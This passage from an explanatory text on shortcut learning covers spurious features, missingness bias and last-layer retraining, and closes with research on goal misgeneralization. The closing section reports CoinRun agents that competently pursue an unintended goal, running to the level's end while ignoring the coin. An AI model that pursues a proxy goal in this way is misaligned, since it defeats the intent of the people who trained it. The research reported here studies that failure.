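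The same caution applies to later tests of large language models. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) takes its standard examples from MNLI and its overlap examples from HANS, whose sentences are generated from templates. A difference in accuracy between the two sets could reflect the overlap, the unusual grammar or the templates.

Necessary features also complicate comparisons of accuracy between groups of examples. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large only on high-overlap pairs, balancing the labels so that overlap didn't predict them. The model still did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments. Low-overlap entailments often require different knowledge, such as that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place. When the researchers instead grouped examples by whether they ended with two exclamation marks, an irrelevant feature, accuracy was similar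 in both groups. A gap in accuracy is therefore better evidence of a shortcut when the feature is irrelevant to the label.

### What "spurious" means

Researchers have called both the director's name and "not" spurious because they use "spurious" in different senses. Of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang reviewed, 126 objected to a correlation because it fails to generalise, 104 because it is irrelevant to the task, 80 because it is harmful and 53 because a human would not use it. Some papers gave more than one reason. Only 12 used a causal definition.

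The broadest definition comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, even the one between "amazing" and positive reviews. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can be negated or sarcastic and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. In an ideal dataset with two labels, each label would therefore have a probability of 50% given any one word:

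P(y | xᵢ) = 0.5

Eisenstein calls this a requirement that individual features be uninformative, and contrasts it with invariance. In his example of reviewers who like pizza, the word "pizza" is informative about the label, but changing the word would not change the label.

The reverse can happen too. Consider four equally common phrases:

| Positive | Negative |
| --- | --- |
| was delicious | was disappointing |
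| wasn't disappointing | wasn't delicious |

Each word appears once in each column, so no single word on its own predicts the label. But changing "delicious" to "disappointing", or "was" to "wasn't", always reverses the correct label. A dataset can therefore meet the standard of *Competency Problems* even though the label depends on every word in it.

Researchers can calculate informativeness from the data without needing a causal theory. Gardner and colleagues used it to find many weak word–label correlations in SNLI that earlier methods had missed. They can also use it to check whether edits have removed such correlations. Gardner and colleagues calculate that, under strong simplifying assumptions, edits that change the label about half the time remove the correlations. In a contrast set of yes-or-no questions, for a typical word, the label had changed in 43% of the edited examples containing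 it, and most of the correlations were gone. In the film-review contrast set, every edit changed the label, and the correlations were about as strong as before. This agrees with the "horror" example, where revising every review reversed the correlation instead of removing it.

Making individual words uninformative doesn't eliminate shortcuts. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example with four training phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. No single word predicts the label, but a model can memorise the pairs and may then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would remove this shortcut, but balancing every combination of words would leave nothing to learn.

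Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that some of these correlations are worth keeping. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else should assume so. A model that never learned this association would be worse at understanding ordinary text, even though the association sometimes fails.

Invariance distinguishes "pizza" from "amazing", but informativeness does not. Invariance also explains why the correlation with "pizza" is more fragile. A new group of reviewers might well dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as a criticism. Researchers can calculate informativeness from the data alone, but not invariance. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on features that, like "pizza" and unlike "amazing", are informative in the data but can be altered without changing the correct label.

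Neither notion can justify every intuition about shortcuts. Many researchers object when a model associates "wasn't" with negative reviews, but not when it associates "disappointing" with them. In Eisenstein's example, both words affect the label, and either can be informative or uninformative depending on how often people use negation. Treating only "wasn't" as a shortcut therefore requires a further reason. Eisenstein suggests that a word like "disappointing" is informative about sentiment in particular, whereas negation can affect the answer in many tasks.

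## Test inputs unlike anything in training

If the gulls in the training photographs were nearly always on beaches, a gull in a forest is an unusual picture, and a gull cut out of one photograph and pasted into another is more unusual still. A wrong answer may show that the classifier relies on the background. It may also show only that the classifier handles strange pictures badly. Researchers call such a picture an off-manifold input. They think of realistic inputs as a thin surface, or manifold, within the huge space of possible inputs, and editing a picture can easily move it off that surface. (Failures of agents in unfamiliar surroundings raise the same doubt.)

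### Why separating correlated features causes trouble

A common way to measure a feature's importance in tabular data is to shuffle its values among the examples and see how much worse the model's predictions become. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that if a table records both sex and pregnancy, shuffling one of them produces pregnant men. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the example of retired children. The model has no training examples of such people, so its predictions for them depend on how its learning method extrapolates.

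Hooker and Mentch demonstrate this with two strongly correlated features, x₁ and x₂, and an outcome that depends only on x₁. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree divides the data into rectangular regions and predicts the average outcome of the training examples in a region. Shuffling x₂ creates points with a high x₁ and a low x₂, where there are almost no training examples. A tree's prediction for such a point therefore comes from examples where both features are high or both are low. Some trees average over the low examples and predict a low outcome even though x₁ is high, which makes x₂ appear to matter.

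In a larger simulation, random forests and neural networks ranked two correlated features above three others that had exactly the same effect on the outcome. Linear models ranked the features correctly, because they apply the same straight-line relationship everywhere. Borgonovo and colleagues propose restricted shuffles that keep the new points close to real ones. A conflict test can use such restrictions only to a limited extent, because it needs combinations that were rare in training.

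### What the random seed has to do with it

A network's accuracy can fall sharply just because its inputs look unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a uniform colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way scored 63.5%, so the remaining pixels contained most of the useful information. Hooker and colleagues conclude that, without retraining, a tester can't tell whether accuracy fell because information was gone or because the images looked different.

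Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument is incomplete. They say that, for a given trained model, replacing part of the input clearly caused the answer to change. Asking what the model would have answered if it had been trained on such inputs means asking about a different model.

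Hase and colleagues' own objection is that explanations based on such inputs can be "socially misaligned", meaning that they convey something other than what people expect them to convey. Someone told that a word was important to a model's answer expects to learn how the model came to treat that word as evidence. But a model can't learn from its training data how to treat an input unlike any of that data. Its answer then depends partly on its prior, meaning the tendencies it has apart from what it learns from the task's data, and partly on the random seed, which sets its initial parameters and the order of the training examples.

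They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to label single words as positive or negative. To measure the importance of "awful", a tester replaces it with BERT's placeholder for a hidden word and records how far the model's confidence drops. The placeholder never occurred in the sentiment training. Suppose two training runs both give "awful" a 95% probability of being negative, but one gives the placeholder 50% and the other 90%. The word's importance is then 45 points in the first run and 5 in the second, although both models treat "awful" the same way.

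### Training on incomplete inputs

Hase and colleagues tested how much the method of removing words matters. They trained BERT and RoBERTa with ten random seeds on SNLI and on SST-2, a sentiment dataset, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of each text at random. They compared five methods: hiding the words from the model's attention mechanism, replacing them with the placeholder, deleting them and closing the gap, setting their numerical representations to zero, and averaging the model's predictions over plausible substitute words.

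Hiding the words and using the placeholder preserved accuracy best. Using zeros gave accuracy up to 10.5 points lower than the placeholder for BERT on SST-2. Plausible substitutes were often more than 10 points below the best method, but that comparison isn't quite fair, because they used a single random selection of words while the other methods took a majority vote over ten. A substitute word can also change what the text means, so lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the text was stranger.

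Their remedy was to train on incomplete inputs too, by adding a copy of every example in a training batch that had the same label but kept only 5% to 50% of the words. This raised BERT's accuracy on incomplete SNLI texts by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between removal methods. Across six datasets, accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average.

These experiments show that unfamiliarity affects accuracy and that training can reduce the effect. Hase and colleagues argue that the seed influences explanations, but they don't separately measure how much, and they acknowledge that their training may not remove this influence entirely.

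They raised an obvious objection themselves, which is that the remedy produces a different model. On BoolQ, removing the most important words that a random search could find lowered the ordinary models' confidence by 55.8 points on average, but that of the specially trained models by only 31.6. The ordinary models may have lost more confidence because they weren't trained on inputs with missing words, or the new training may have taught the models to depend less on any one word, since a model that needs a particular word fails whenever that word is missing. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

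Hase and colleagues answer that developers can use the specially trained model for the actual task, so that the explanations describe the model in use. This is a good answer for a developer who can still choose a model, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to test an existing one.

Retraining can also introduce a new shortcut. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes how a network retrained on images with missing parts can learn to predict the label from the shape of the hole. Choosing the missing parts at random, as Hase and colleagues did, avoids this because the holes are then unrelated to the label.

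Training on cue-conflict images would defeat the purpose of the test, because the labels would teach the network which cue to use. Labelling a cat with elephant skin "cat", for example, teaches it to go by shape. A developer could instead train on manipulated images whose cues agree, which would make the manipulation familiar without favouring either cue. But an auditor would still be testing a different model from the original.

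### Missingness bias

Blanking part of an image often pushes a network towards particular answers. Jain, Salman and colleagues call this missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). When they covered random squares of ImageNet photographs in black, a ResNet-50 increasingly answered "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton". These answers make some sense for a picture full of black squares, but they reveal little about what was under the squares. The network's answers also changed quickly when the experimenters covered the least relevant parts first.

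This can easily look like reliance on a cue. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues blanked out the people in 21,634 photographs and checked whether networks still reported the other objects. The ResNet-50's answers changed more than those of a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and can leave some of them out. A tester using only the ResNet-50 might have concluded that it relied on the people as a cue to the other objects.

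Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found the same kind of skew in medical models. A classifier that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan switched to "healthy" after they blanked irrelevant areas, although the tumour was still visible. They measure the skew by comparing how often the model gives each answer on blanked and on complete inputs. If q_c is the share of blanked inputs that receive answer c, and p_c is the share of complete inputs that do, then

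missingness bias = Σ_c q_c log(q_c / p_c)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the shares are equal. For example, if the share of "tumour" answers falls from 50% to 20%, the bias is 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. The measure does not detect errors that cancel out, so it stays at zero if as many answers switch from "tumour" to "healthy" as the other way.

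Sridhar and colleagues correct the skew without changing the model's parameters. If z is the list of scores the model gives to the possible answers, their method replaces it with

R(z) = Wz + b

They choose W and b so that the corrected answer on a blanked input matches the model's own answer on the complete input as closely as possible. Because the skew grows as more of the input disappears, they fit a separate correction for each amount of blanking. The table gives the average bias without correction, after retraining on blanked inputs, and after calibration:

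| Data | No correction | Retrained | Calibrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Brain scans** | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| **Chest X-rays** | 0.170 | 0.0267 | 0.0088 |
| **Medical exam questions** | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.0009 |

Calibration reduced the bias by a factor of at least 15 on all three, though retraining worked better on brain scans. A single correction for all amounts of blanking usually did worse than retraining. Leaving the patches out of a vision transformer had worked well for Jain and colleagues, but on chest X-rays it lowered the bias only from 0.170 to 0.150.

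Calibration partly avoids the objection about testing a different model, because everything up to the output scores stays the same. But it could hide the effect a tester wants to measure. Suppose a bird classifier relies on water to recognise waterbirds, so that blanking the background makes it output "landbird" more often. A correction fitted on those same pictures would cancel that shift. Fitting the correction on pictures with randomly blanked patches would be safer. The experiments also cover only missing information, so they don't show whether calibration helps when two cues conflict.

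### Checking a conflict test for artefacts

A tester can usually do more by adding comparisons than by correcting the model. The most useful one applies the same manipulation without creating a conflict, as the Mixed-Same images do for background swaps. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into ten kinds of bird, and the tester pastes the same cut-out birds first onto backgrounds that suit them and then onto backgrounds that suit another kind:

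| Test images | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| **Original photographs** | 90% |
| **Pasted, background agrees** | 80% |
| **Pasted, background conflicts** | 55% |

Accuracy falls by 35 points in total, but pasting the birds without any conflict already lowers it by 10, so only the remaining 25 points are evidence about the conflict.

The subtraction removes the general effect of pasting, but not the effect of an unusual combination. A gull in a forest might confuse a classifier even if it doesn't take the forest as evidence for a woodpecker. The wrong answers help to distinguish such confusion from reliance on the background. The classifier gets 45 of every 100 conflicting pictures wrong. If these errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, about 5 of them would match the background. If 30 match it, the background is clearly influencing the answers.

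Pasting may also make the bird harder to recognise, for instance by roughening its outline, so the classifier relies on the background more than it normally would. When the background matches the bird, this still gives correct answers, so accuracy on those pictures doesn't reveal the problem. The 25 points therefore measure the effect of conflict in pasted pictures, and the effect in ordinary photographs could be smaller.

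The tester should check that people still recognise the birds and agree on the labels. If they can't, the manipulation may have destroyed the content, and the classifier's errors are weak evidence about shortcuts. If they can, the information is still there, but the classifier may be unable to use it in this form. People and classifiers also need comparable conditions. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) found that a previously reported difference in object recognition disappeared under more equal conditions.

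As with shape and texture, the tester should also show the classifier each cue alone: the bird on a plain background, and the background without a bird. If it classifies both correctly, it can use each cue on its own, though one may still have more influence when they are combined. Failure is harder to interpret, because a bird on a plain background is also an unusual picture.

It also helps to create the conflict in more than one way. Jain and colleagues repeated their experiments with several fill colours, blurring, different patch sizes and irregular patches. The bias appeared each time, so it can't be due only to black squares. It was weaker with blurring, but some content was still visible in the blurred regions. Agreement between methods is less convincing if they share a flaw. For example, every solid fill leaves an artificial edge, and different style-transfer programs may all leave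 traces of an object's contours in its texture.

Where possible, the tester should use real photographs of gulls in forests or render the scenes from 3D models, as Leclerc and colleagues did with teapots in animal skins. Real photographs have no traces of cutting and pasting, but they are rare and may differ in other ways, such as showing the gull smaller in the frame, partly hidden or in shade. Rendering lets the tester change only the background while keeping size, pose and lighting fixed. However, rendered pictures look artificial, so the tester still needs a matching rendered set in which bird and background agree.

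## Classifiers that use the shortcut but represent the intended feature

A classifier that labels a gull in a forest "woodpecker" may have learned nothing about gulls, or it may contain all the information needed to recognise the gull but give it too little weight in its final calculation. A conflict test gives the same result in both cases, but a classifier that already represents gulls is much easier to correct.

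An image classifier can be divided into two parts. The earlier layers turn a picture into a list of numbers called activations (2,048 in a ResNet-50). The last layer scores each label by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results. An activation that carries reliable information about the bird has little effect on the answer if its weight is small or if other activations outweigh it.

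### Removing the background

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, looked for such neglected information in networks trained on Waterbirds, the benchmark of birds pasted onto land and water scenes. They trained a ResNet-50 on each of four versions of the training set. In three versions, the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the pictures, and in the fourth, every bird was on plain grey. They tested each network on ordinary Waterbirds pictures and on the same birds against grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

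| Training pictures | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on plain grey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Background matches in 50%** | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| **Background matches in 95%** | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| **Background matches in 100%** | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| **Plain grey only** | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The first three scores differ by more than 50 points on ordinary pictures but by only one point on plain grey, so the network that scored 38.4% could recognise the birds about as well as the one trained with uninformative backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern when they reversed the task, so that the network had to name the scene and the bird was the shortcut. When birds and scenes matched perfectly in training, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary pictures and 92.7% on scenes without birds.

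The network in the last row was trained on Waterbirds pictures without backgrounds, yet it scored only 75.2% on ordinary pictures, about the same as the network trained with 95% matching. It may have learned associations with scenery during its pretraining on ImageNet, or the unfamiliar backgrounds may have disrupted its predictions. A low worst-group score therefore doesn't prove that a network learned the shortcut from the Waterbirds training set.

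### How the evidence adds up

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a Waterbirds picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. In an invented example, positive numbers are evidence for "waterbird" and negative numbers are evidence for "landbird":

| Picture | Bird | Background | Total | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Gull over water** | +2 | +3 | +5 | Waterbird |
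| **Gull in a forest** | +2 | −3 | −1 | Landbird |
| **Gull on plain grey** | +2 | 0 | +2 | Waterbird |

The bird contributes the same evidence in each picture, but in the forest the background outweighs it. A network that did not represent birds would have a total of −3 for the forest picture and give the same wrong answer. The two networks can be distinguished with the grey picture, because the one that did not represent birds would have a total of zero.

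The sum also explains why a network that relies heavily on backgrounds can still classify some cue-conflict images correctly. A very distinctive gull that contributed +4 would outweigh the forest background.

Correcting the forest answer doesn't require any new information about birds. Suppose the +2 comes from a bird activation of 1 with a weight of 2, and the −3 from a background activation of −1 with a weight of 3. Changing the weights to 3 and 0.5, while leaving the earlier layers unchanged, gives a total of +2.5.

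### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues turned this idea into a method called deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the whole network on the biased data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Take held-out examples with known groups. Keep the whole smallest group and an equally large random sample of each other group, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. For Waterbirds, this leaves about 500 pictures.
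4. Run these examples through the frozen layers and fit a new last layer to their activations.
5. Repeat the sampling and fitting ten times, and average the weights.

With two labels, coded as y = +1 and −1, step 4 looks for the weights w and constant b that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · zᵢ + b))) + c Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Here zᵢ is the list of activations for example i. The first term is small when the scores agree with the labels. The second term is a penalty that pushes many weights to zero, and the experimenters tune its strength c on held-out data. The penalty helps because there are about four times as many activations as pictures. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

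The next table compares worst-group accuracy before and after retraining with group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on its worst group. CivilComments is a collection of online comments labeled as toxic or not, and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions a demographic group such as women or Muslims.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
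| **Waterbirds** | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| **CelebA** | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| **MultiNLI** | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| **CivilComments** | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Retraining lowered average accuracy, for example from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds, because the average weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually gives the right answer.

The 500 balanced pictures could hardly have taught the network about birds from nothing. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on the balanced data, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%. Instead, the balanced pictures supply counterexamples to the shortcut. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that retraining the last layer gave no improvement when the held-out groups were as unbalanced as the training groups. Their experiments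 didn't support their expectation that part of the benefit would come from differences in how a network represents new and familiar examples.

Group DRO also seems to work mostly by changing the weighting. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) compared it with ordinary training on Waterbirds in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. Worst-group accuracy was initially 90.6% with group DRO and 68.8% with ordinary training. After they retrained the last layer of both networks, ordinary training was slightly ahead, 91.1% to 90.0%. If group DRO had produced a much better representation of birds, it should still have been ahead after the retraining.

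It is less clear that the networks learned about birds from the biased data, because they had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. Kirichenko and colleagues took an ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds, fitted only a new last layer, and got 88.7%. With a network that started from random weights, they got 53.9% even after retraining the last layer. Most of the information about birds in the Waterbirds networks therefore probably came from ImageNet and remained after the biased training. CelebA is better evidence of learning despite a shortcut, because retraining the last layer of a network that started from random weights raised its score from 39.8% to 85.0%.

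### Dominoes

Kirichenko and colleagues avoided the question of earlier training by training small networks from random weights on artificial pictures called Dominoes. The top half of each picture shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the shortcut. The bottom half shows the intended feature, which is a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the version of the task. The top digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training pictures.

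With perfect matching, worst-group accuracy was 0% in all three versions. To test whether the networks still had information about the bottom half, the experimenters first replaced the top digit with black. This is like putting a bird on plain grey, but they point out that it can mislead. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network may treat a black top half as evidence for the label that goes with 1. That half then counts as, say, −1 instead of 0, and can outweigh correct evidence from the bottom digit.

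They therefore also fitted a new last layer to the activations, using pictures in which the two halves were unrelated. When the halves had matched in 95% or 99% of the original training pictures, the new layer identified the bottom half almost as accurately as a network trained on bottom halves alone. When they had matched in 100%, it still did well if the bottom half showed a second digit or clothing, even though the original networks had misclassified every picture in their worst group.

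A further control makes the 100% result less impressive. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top digit alone, without any bottom half, and then fitted a new last layer in the same way. These networks scored 92.5% on 7 versus 9, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles. Activations useful for telling 0 from 1 evidently also help to tell a coat from a dress. The networks trained on both halves with perfect matching did clearly better than this control only on 7 versus 9, where they scored about 99%. They did no better on clothing and vehicles, so there is no evidence that they had learned anything specific about the bottom half in those versions. Networks trained with 95% or 99% matching beat the control in all three versions.

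### Why decodable does not mean used

The readout used to decode a property has its own training data and weights, so it may pick up information that the network's last layer ignores.

An untrained network most clearly shows that a feature can be decoded without being used. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) showed an AlexNet with random weights pictures of large letters built from small copies of another letter. A readout from one of its layers could identify either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. The network had not learned any task, so it can't have been using either letter to solve one. A decoding score is therefore hard to interpret without the score for an untrained network, or for one trained only on the shortcut.

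The shortcut can also remain decodable in a network that no longer needs it. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained networks on artificial data with an easy shortcut and a harder intended feature. When the shortcut was strongly correlated with the label, the networks still represented it after they had learned the intended feature well. Finding background information inside a bird classifier is therefore weak evidence that the background determines its answers.

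Failure to decode a property is not conclusive either, because readouts have biases of their own. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that a standard linear readout favours directions in which the activations vary a lot. When it can separate the labels perfectly, it tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, which amounts to minimising

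Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ

where λₖ is the variance of the activations in direction k, and vₖ is how much the readout relies on that direction after rescaling to equal variance. Relying on a direction with a variance of 25 costs only a twenty-fifth as much as relying on one with a variance of 1. If the shortcut varies more than the intended feature, a readout trained on biased data will therefore tend to choose the shortcut, even when the intended feature is available.

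Whitening removes this preference by transforming the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time, whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy as long as there were fewer irrelevant dimensions than examples.

### When the intended feature is lost

A network that relies on a shortcut doesn't always retain the intended feature. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on pictures in which two properties, such as colour and shape, both predicted the label perfectly. The networks always favoured the property that had been easier to decode before training. In some layers, training removed information about the other property, making it harder to decode than it had been with the initial random weights.

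They also tested whether a network would use an easier rule even if it was less accurate. Each input was a string of 32 ones and zeros. An easy property of the first half could be computed with a simple weighted sum, while a hard property of the second half required a more complicated combination of entries. The hard property matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied on the easy one even when it matched only 80% of the time. The hard property could be decoded reliably only when the network was using it, and more powerful readouts hardly helped. In this case, when the network relied on the easy property, information about the hard one was missing from the representation the last layer received.

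Qiu and colleagues explain part of this with a calculation. Let λ be the share of training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the intended feature. Once a network has learned the shortcut, it already gets most examples right, so there is less error left to drive further learning. Under simplifying assumptions, the training signal for the intended feature shrinks to a fraction

4λ(1 − λ)

of what it would be without the correlation. That is 36% when λ = 0.9, about 4% when λ = 0.99 and nothing when λ = 1. This fits the Dominoes results, where even 1% of mismatched pictures made a large difference.

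In their experiments, the networks eventually learned the intended feature even with λ = 0.99, but they were trained on an unlimited supply of new examples. Different neurons learned the two features, and retraining the last layer worked mainly by reducing the weights on the shortcut's neurons. Their theory suggests that neurons committed to the shortcut stop learning the intended feature, so a small network might have no neurons left to learn it.

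Noise in the labels can have a similar effect. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analyse a simple network whose labels depend on the intended feature plus some noise, while the shortcut is a noisy copy of the label. If the two noise variances are η_c² for the intended feature and η_s² for the shortcut, the best fit to the training data gives the intended feature a share

α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²)

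of the weight. With variances of 1 and 4, the share is 80%. With 4 and 1 it is 20%, and a new last layer would have to scale up the intended feature fivefold to restore it. If the earlier layers have mixed the two features in the same activations, this also scales up the noise from the shortcut.

They tested the prediction by flipping some of the labels and comparing last-layer retraining on an ImageNet network before and after it had trained on the biased data. On a version of Dominoes, training on the biased data changed the accuracy after retraining by between +6.7 and −12 points, depending on which feature was noisier. On Waterbirds, where the background doesn't match the bird in 5% of the training pictures, it raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points with clean labels but lowered it by 5.5 points when 10% of the labels were flipped. In the latter case, the network had lost information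 about birds that it had before this training. Surgeons' ink marks could plausibly do similar damage in a skin-lesion classifier.

Medical images also show how hard it can be to tell whether retraining has worked. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) used photographs of skin lesions in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* Nearly half of the photographs of benign lesions show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, but none of those of malignant lesions do.

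| Test images | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Benign, no patch** | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| **Benign, patch** | 100% | 95.8% |
| **Malignant, no patch** | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| **Malignant, patch** | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy before retraining. That group's accuracy rose by 21 points after retraining, but benign lesions without a patch then became the least accurate group, at 77.7%, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

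Before retraining, the patch made almost no difference to accuracy on malignant lesions, so it can't explain most of the original errors on them. Only about 12% of the training images were malignant, which may have made "benign" the default answer. After retraining, the patch affected accuracy on malignant lesions more, and the classifier was more accurate on images with a patch in both classes. This is possibly because Le and colleagues had to paste patches onto malignant images to create the missing group. The new last layer could have learned a new shortcut by distinguishing pasted patches from real ones.

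Le and colleagues also examined individual neurons, using maps of the image areas that activate them. Some neurons responded to the lesion until a patch appeared, then to the patch. Changing the weight of such a neuron in the last layer can't separate the lesion from the patch, although combining several neurons might. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the maps may be inaccurate.

Retraining the last layer also only partly shifts a network from texture to shape. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, in which texture no longer predicts the label. Its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, but training all the layers on those images gives 81.4%. The ordinary network evidently represents some shape information that it underuses, but reweighting its last layer doesn't make it classify mainly by shape.

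### What a behavioural test can reveal

A conflict test measures how a classifier weighs the cues in a picture, which is what matters for predicting its answers on similar pictures, but it doesn't fully show what the classifier represents. With perfect matching, the Dominoes networks for digits and for vehicles both scored 0% on their worst group. A new last layer could recover the second digit about 99% of the time, but it could identify the vehicle little better than a control not trained on vehicles, which scored 61.4%. Correcting the digit network therefore requires only new last-layer weights, while the vehicle network still has to learn what cars and trucks look like.

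Other behavioural tests can reveal more than a cue-conflict test does. The pictures of birds on plain grey exposed the neglected information about the birds without access to the network's activations. If a classifier fails on such pictures, a readout from its activations can help show whether the information is missing or the blank background caused the failure.

For larger models, the answer also depends on which part of the model is tested. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) compares three image encoders before and after they were trained as part of a vision-language model (Molmo, mPLUG-Owl or PaliGemma). It uses greyscale pictures to test whether a readout can recover an object's identity and usual colour. The effect of the further training varied, and in two of the models it made the object's identity harder to decode from the encoder. The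 model's later layers could still extract this information, so a lower score for the encoder doesn't mean that the whole model has lost it. Unlike the earlier experiments with prompts, the study doesn't test which cue the models follow when two conflict.

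## Testing an agent's goal with the same designs

A classifier gives one answer per picture, while an agent takes a series of actions, each of which affects what it observes next. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward. An episode is one run, from the starting position until the task ends or time runs out.

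Two goals that earn the same reward in every training episode are both candidate goals, since either would explain the agent's behaviour.

### A coin at the end of every level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created such a case with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the episode and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so getting the coin and going to the end earned the same reward.

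After training on 100,000 levels, the agent could reliably reach the end. The experimenters then put the coin at random places within reach, and the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent stays competent in a new situation but appears to pursue a goal other than the intended one. An agent that dies or gets stuck has a competence failure instead.

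In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment at DeepMind with a different training algorithm and a network that has a memory. They trained it from ten random seeds, tested each trained agent on 1,000 episodes, and found the same behaviour. Their definition is stricter because the agent must also be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, so running past a coin it could not have reached would not count. The agent doesn't have to represent a goal internally, but its behaviour must amount to performing some task well.

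### Getting the coin by accident

An agent that only goes right will still touch some coins on the way, so a tester needs to know how many. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy that ignored the coin would still hit it. Their agent hit the coin more often than this baseline, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training, so seeing the coin may have influenced it slightly. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible to their original agent and found that it earned almost the same reward as before, so it was evidently getting its coins by accident.

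A comparison with a different baseline was less conclusive. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a standard agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a crude policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The 3.63-point gap is too large to be due to chance over so many levels, but the trained agent may have been slightly attracted to the coin, or it may only have been better at avoiding monsters and holes, which would let it get further and bump into more coins.

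Making the coin invisible separates these explanations, because the agent can no longer see the coin but is just as good at avoiding monsters. Armstrong and colleagues instead watched what the agent did. In one level, it jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. This is good evidence that getting the coin was not its goal in that level, but it doesn't show how the agent behaved in the other 49,999.

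The same problem affects the paper's main result. Two of the five authors, including Armstrong, are from the company Aligned AI, and the paper tests a proprietary method. The method compared the training levels with unrewarded experience from 50 levels where the coin had been moved, and produced two possible reward functions. A person chose the one that matched the coin, and the agent then trained on it in the new levels. It got the coin 71.70% of the time, but some of the improvement could come from extra practice in the new type of level. The agent also turned back for the coin in the level where the standard agent had stayed at the wall, which is stronger evidence that its goal had changed.

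### Moving the coin during training

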